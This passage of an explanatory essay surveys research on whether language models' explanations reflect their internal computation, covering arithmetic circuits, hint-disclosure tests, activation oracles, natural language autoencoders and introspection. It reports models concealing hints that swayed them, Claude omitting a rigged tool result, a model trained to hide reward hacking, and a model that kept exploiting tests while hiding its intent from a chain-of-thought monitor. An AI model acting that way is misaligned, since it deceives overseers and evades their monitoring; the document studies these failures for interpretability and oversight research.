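A driving model can give reasons that fit the car's movements even if those reasons did not determine what the car did. Language models have the same problem, but they are easier to study because the only action to explain is their answer, and researchers can record every activation that led to it. Because these models learn mostly from text, a method that made their explanations faithful would show that faithfulness does not require sensorimotor grounding.

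### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic. They broke the model's activations into simpler patterns and traced how each pattern influenced later ones. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One combined rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and gave a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and gave a total ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

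When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one in the model. A stranger could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about this case, just as a stranger could have given the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings.

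The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many correct sums, and any method that produced the right digits would have helped predict them. The text also contained many explanations of addition, most of which describe carrying. Predicting the next word never required the model to compare those explanations with its own method.

Models other than Claude also add in unusual ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a corkscrew. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as you can find the time five hours from now by turning a clock's hour hand.

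### Hints that models do not mention

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought a model writes before its answer is faithful, by giving models questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. DeepLearning.AI's article *Reasoning for No Reason* describes six kinds of hint, which the researchers added to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer.

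The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the prompts were potentially harmful, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. The models also disclosed less on harder questions.

This kind of test may understate how well chain of thought usually reflects a model's computation, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, while a long calculation may depend on the written steps. Similarly, the text produced by the robot DeepThinkVLA mattered most when it supplied information the robot couldn't get elsewhere. But a supervisor also needs to know about influences that a model can act on without writing them down, such as a preference for whatever answer a user seems to want.

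The test has become less useful for newer Claude models because, according to Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes about each new model), these models no longer use such hints. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so the test doesn't show whether newer models would be more open about influences they do follow.

### Speaking and acting from the same small state

One way to connect an explanation with its cause is to build a system whose words and actions both depend on the same small set of information. Bengio's proposal for an agent that can describe its own high-level state is the best-known design of this kind. Bengio writes it as three equations, one for each network:

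hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

Here s is what the agent observes at time t, h is its full internal state, and c is the small state that C selects from h, with random noise z varying the selection. U turns c into words, u. Bengio calls c the "conscious state", meaning only that its contents are available for speech, reasoning and controlling behaviour.

The warehouse robot in the earlier example stopped because of glare on the floor but reported that it had stopped for a person. Its full state, h, might represent the glare, the person, the battery level and the layout of the aisle. If C selects the glare, and both the wheels and the sentence depend only on c, the robot stops because of the glare and reports it. But if the wheels can also use h directly, the glare can stop the robot while C selects the person. Bengio expected actions to depend on c, but his equations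 do not prevent them from also depending directly on h.

The proposed training does not solve this problem. Bengio adds a "verifier", V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), which compares an earlier small state with the agent's present state and estimates whether the earlier one was true. If c contained the prediction that a pile of blocks would fall, V would score it highly once the blocks had fallen. This rewards accurate statements about the world, but an accurate statement need not be the reason for an action. Bengio also points out that V is not enough to train C's selection, because C would select facts that are easy to predict but useless if it were trained only for accuracy. He leaves open what else should guide the selection.

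Engineers could make every action depend only on the state c, but a state small enough to describe in a sentence may be too coarse to control a car or a gripper.

A trained language model may already contain some representations it can describe and others it can't. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a set of representations that a model can put into words, which they call J-space. Such a set could make explanations more faithful only where it includes the causes of an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could name the number 95, but it did not describe the rough estimate that helped produce it.

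### Translating by effect

Another approach is to leave the system's internal code unchanged and find words that have the same effect. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein trained pairs of software agents to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors, which they called neuralese. These vectors had no existing translations, so the researchers had people play the same games using ordinary language. They then treated a vector and a phrase as having the same meaning if each led a listener to the same beliefs about the situation.

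In one game, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. Suppose a vector m leads the receiving driver to believe there is an 80% chance that the other car will wait and a 20% chance that it will go. Suppose also that the phrase "you first" gives chances of 75% and 25%, and "I'm going" gives 10% and 90%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two sets of beliefs are. For a vector m and a phrase w, it is

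D(m, w) = Σ P(x | m) × log₂[P(x | m) / P(x | w)]

where x stands for each possibility, and Σ means adding the results for all of them. With these made-up numbers, the divergence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.01 bits

for "you first" and

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.97 bits

for "I'm going". The better translation of m is therefore "you first". In practice, the method averages the divergence over many situations before choosing a phrase.

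This method compares only what a listener would conclude from each message, so the agent and the person don't need identical concepts. Andreas and colleagues proved that if a message and its translation lead to closely enough matched beliefs, a listener who acts on the translation will do nearly as well as one who received the original message.

Translating an agent's message can show what the agent conveyed about the situation, but not why it acted. Two phrases may also produce the same beliefs in every recorded game but different beliefs elsewhere, as "red" and "left" would if the red object were always on the left. Translation also requires people to be able to play the same game as the agent. They can do this when the game involves two cars at a junction, but no comparable game exists for most of what happens inside a large language model.

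### Training on the results of experiments

Researchers can also measure what causes a model's answers, then train a model to report the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. One of their three kinds of question was about what sort of text activates a particular pattern inside the model. If the pattern is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".

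Another kind of question was what would happen if the researchers replaced some of the model's activations. For example, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replaced some of the activations in that computation with ones from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed. The last kind was whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint like those in Anthropic's test, and what the new answer would be.

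The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was completely correct, in per cent.

| Change to Qwen3-8B or its input | Qwen3-8B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen3-8B without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace some activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Remove the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed in about half. Training greatly improved these predictions, and the information needed to improve them was available. The gap between the two trained models also suggests that a model learns to explain itself more easily than it learns to explain a different model.

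That advantage may come more from similarity than from being the same model. When the researchers trained several models to describe patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, its predecessor Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Models with less similar activations did worse, even when they were much larger. The match also reduced the training data needed, and Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with under 1% of the training examples.

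Training changes a model, so the trained copy was explaining the earlier version, not itself. A developer who wanted an up-to-date explanation would have to repeat the measurements after each round of training or show that the old ones still held. The training is also only as good as the experiments behind it. Li and colleagues recommend checking important explanations with further tests, and they warn that people may trust a model too much because it seems to explain itself well.

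Activation oracles use similar training for more open questions. An oracle is a language model that takes as input another model's activations and a question about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about its text, and questions about which words came before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations.

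The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one test, developers had trained a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

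Asking an oracle how sure it is does not help to tell whether its answer is right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that named the secret word correctly between 17% and 65% of the time. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both its right answer and its wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times was much more informative, because the right answer came up in 75% of the replies and the wrong one in 10%.

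Oracles did better still when they only had to score a list of twenty possible words, which more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. But someone looking for an unknown fault in a model usually has no such list.

Training can also make an oracle miss particular information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on the activations of a model hiding the word "moon" became worse at finding that word, although they had expected it to become especially good at this. In the clearest set of results, oracles recovered the secret word 94% of the time when trained on an ordinary model, 71% when trained on a model with a different secret, and 35% when trained on a model with the same secret.

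A simple statistical test could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle did not give it as an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training and so never helped to tell one example from another, much as a robot can learn to ignore an instruction that never varies. When models refused outright to discuss their secrets, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

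### Rebuilding an activation from a description

Training on known answers works only where researchers can find the answers. Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them more accurately.

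The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means the reconstructions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average activation every time. After practicing on summaries of text, but before this training, the autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4. They scored 0.6 to 0.8 after this training.

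A small example shows why a high score doesn't make a description true. Suppose each activation contains only two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real one. The first is 4 for texts about Korean history and −4 for recipes. The second is 1 if the text names a particular person and −1 if it doesn't. The four possible activations, (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), are equally common. Their mean is (0, 0), and each has a squared distance of 4² + 1² = 17 from it.

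| What the description does | Reconstruction of (4, 1) | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no useful information | (0, 0) | 17 | 0 |
| Gets the topic right and the detail wrong | (4, −1) | 4 | 0.76 |
| Gets the topic right and omits the detail | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.94 |
| Gets both right | (4, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A verbaliser that always got the detail wrong would still score 0.76, because the topic accounts for most of the variance. The reconstructor might learn to ignore such details because they are unreliable. It would then rebuild (4, 0), and the description would score 0.94 with or without the false detail.

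Real descriptions contain errors of this kind. The verbaliser's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

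The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they could not check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely thought from the topic and report it even if the activation did not contain it.

Changing the description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They had the reconstructor produce an activation from each version, then added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". The rest of the time, the edit failed or garbled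 the line, so the description captured part of the plan at best.

The method can also reveal what a chain of thought or an answer leaves out. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude gave 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis, which traced the influence of individual patterns, supported this by showing that the earlier answer influenced Claude's response more than the tool's result did.

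Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions often referred to a test when the model's own text did not. This happened in 16% of trials in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations with users, the rate was below 1%. On a test involving blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than Claude's own text did. The percentages are useful for comparison, but they depend on how many words the researchers sample.

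In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known errors in the scoring system used to train it and to hide this. An automated investigator with an autoencoder found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an investigator with other tools and no access to the training data. The method takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is better suited to investigating a few suspicious cases than to checking everything a model does.

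### Whether models can observe themselves

All these methods either pass an extracted activation to another network or train a model on the results of experiments. It would be simpler if a model could observe and report its own state, and some experiments suggest that models can do this to a limited extent. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. They answered correctly often enough to suggest that they sometimes detected the change.

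*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such results prove less than they seem to. It sets two conditions for introspection. First, the report must depend on information about the model's internal state that an outsider couldn't get from the input alone (privileged access). Second, the model must represent its own state as a state, for example as "my answer was a guess", and not merely respond to it.

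They first re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. The inputs were sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that one hated her. A simple classifier given only these sentences predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the models may not have used any private information. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

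This second result shows that the original experiment was not good evidence that models have access to states that matter to their behaviour. It doesn't show that they lack such access, because the failure was on a meaningless direction. A person who can report being hungry might also fail to report an arbitrary mixture of heart rate, hunger and the position of one toe.

Singh and colleagues added a new condition to Lindsey's experiment. In some trials, they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations alone. A model that could detect interference with its activations should have distinguished the two situations. The four models they tested often reported interference when there was none, even when given explicit instructions about the difference. They may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models,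 which are not available outside Anthropic, and those models might do better.

Li and colleagues' results favour privileged access, since Qwen learned to predict the effects of hints on itself much better than Llama did. But Qwen may have worked out how it would answer without the hint, as someone might predict her own choice by imagining the options. Qwen would then be using information that an outsider lacks, but without observing the original computation. Singh and colleagues make the same point about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could.

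For explanations, the second of their conditions may not matter much. A fuel gauge doesn't represent itself as having a sensor, but a driver can rely on it because the level of fuel moves the needle. A model that reliably reported which hint had changed its answer would be just as useful, whether or not it counted as introspecting. The experiments on added concepts raise a more practical problem, because a report can depend on the model's internal state and still describe the wrong feature of it, just as a faulty gauge might respond to temperature as well as fuel.

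### What the report has to depend on

These attempts suggest four requirements for a trustworthy report. The most basic is that the report must depend causally on the internal state it describes, and that this state must influence the action. Finding information in an activation is not enough to establish this. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some patterns in its activations responded strongly to particular names, but when fifteen of them were removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the sentences. A report based on those patterns would have described something that was present and had some influence, but was rarely needed for choosing the right name.

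Sensorimotor grounding doesn't supply this causal connection. The driving model ORION lacked it, even though its reasons and its driving depended on the same language model. Similarly, a robot could learn "slippery" by dropping wet bottles, yet its speech could depend on a different part of the network from its grip. A design like Bengio's would help if the grip could be controlled only through the part of the network that the report depends on. It would also help to test the robot by changing its internal estimate of friction and checking that both the grip and the report change.

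### Leaving out what matters

The report must also cover whatever mattered to the action. A chain of thought that lists three good arguments for an answer but omits the professor's hint may contain no false statements. In the example with two numbers, the detail about a named person accounts for only 1/17 of the variance, about 6%. But if the next word is that person's name, the detail determines what the model writes. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description includes the deciding factor.

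What a description includes can also depend on which part of the network researchers examine. In the experiment with the hidden aim, descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned errors in the scoring system. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's specific habits but not the errors. A supervisor who examined only the later activations would have learned about some of the model's habits but not the reason for them.

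Grounding might help or hinder a robot in reporting its own computation. A robot that has learned words for pressure, slipping and balance could mention causes that a text-only controller doesn't measure. But learning to move also produces a lot of information that is hard to put into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. The more a robot relies on such skills, the more its reports are likely to omit.

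### Words that the listener understands in the same way

A report can depend on the right cause and include it, yet still mislead if its words mean something different to the listener. Natural language autoencoders could easily have developed a private code between the verbaliser and reconstructor, because their main reward doesn't require ordinary English. In some early runs without training on summaries, the text did become garbled even as the score rose.

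Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code in the later versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, which a human reader could also understand.

Sensorimotor grounding is most likely to help in tying verbal reports to internal computation. Suppose a warehouse robot puts a box down and reports that it was too heavy. If the robot learned "heavy" from the strain on its motors, the word refers to a state that could have made it put the box down. If it learned the word only from captions, it might call any large box heavy, even an empty one. A worker who trusted that report would fetch a trolley they didn't need.

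Even the first robot might mean something different by "heavy" than the worker does, because it has learned what is heavy for its own arm. To be understood, it also has to know what people can lift, or it can give the weight in kilograms instead.

The method from *Translating Neuralese* suggests a direct test. Researchers could give the robot's report to some workers and show others the box's weight and the robot's lifting limit. If both groups made the same predictions about what the robot would do with the next ten boxes, the word would have conveyed what it should. Bodily experience matters little for many reports from language models. For example, a user can understand "I chose A because the prompt mentioned a professor" without sharing a sense of strain or balance with the model.

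### Staying accurate under training

A model's reports may stop being accurate if training rewards something other than accuracy. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by exploiting the tests. To discourage this, a second model read its chain of thought and penalised any stated intention to cheat. With enough training, the first model still cheated but stopped stating its intention to.

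Ordinary training can have a milder effect of the same kind. If people rate explanations without knowing what happened inside the model, they will tend to prefer the convincing ones. Most raters would probably prefer the textbook account of 36 + 59 to a true account of rough totals and last digits. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

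Developers can reduce the pressure by keeping the chain of thought out of the reward, or by rewarding reports for agreeing with experiments, as Li and colleagues did. They can also reserve some experiments for testing, so that a model can't learn just to pass the test. The blind spots in activation oracles show that checking tools need the same precautions, since training also shapes their outputs.

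Grounding offers little protection against false explanations of a robot's own actions. A robot that was wrong about a box's weight could find out by lifting the box again. Physical experience would not correct a false statement about why the robot put the box down, because the box would be on the floor whatever the reason. If the robot were rewarded for explanations that its owner accepted, it would learn to give those explanations regardless of how much physical experience it had.
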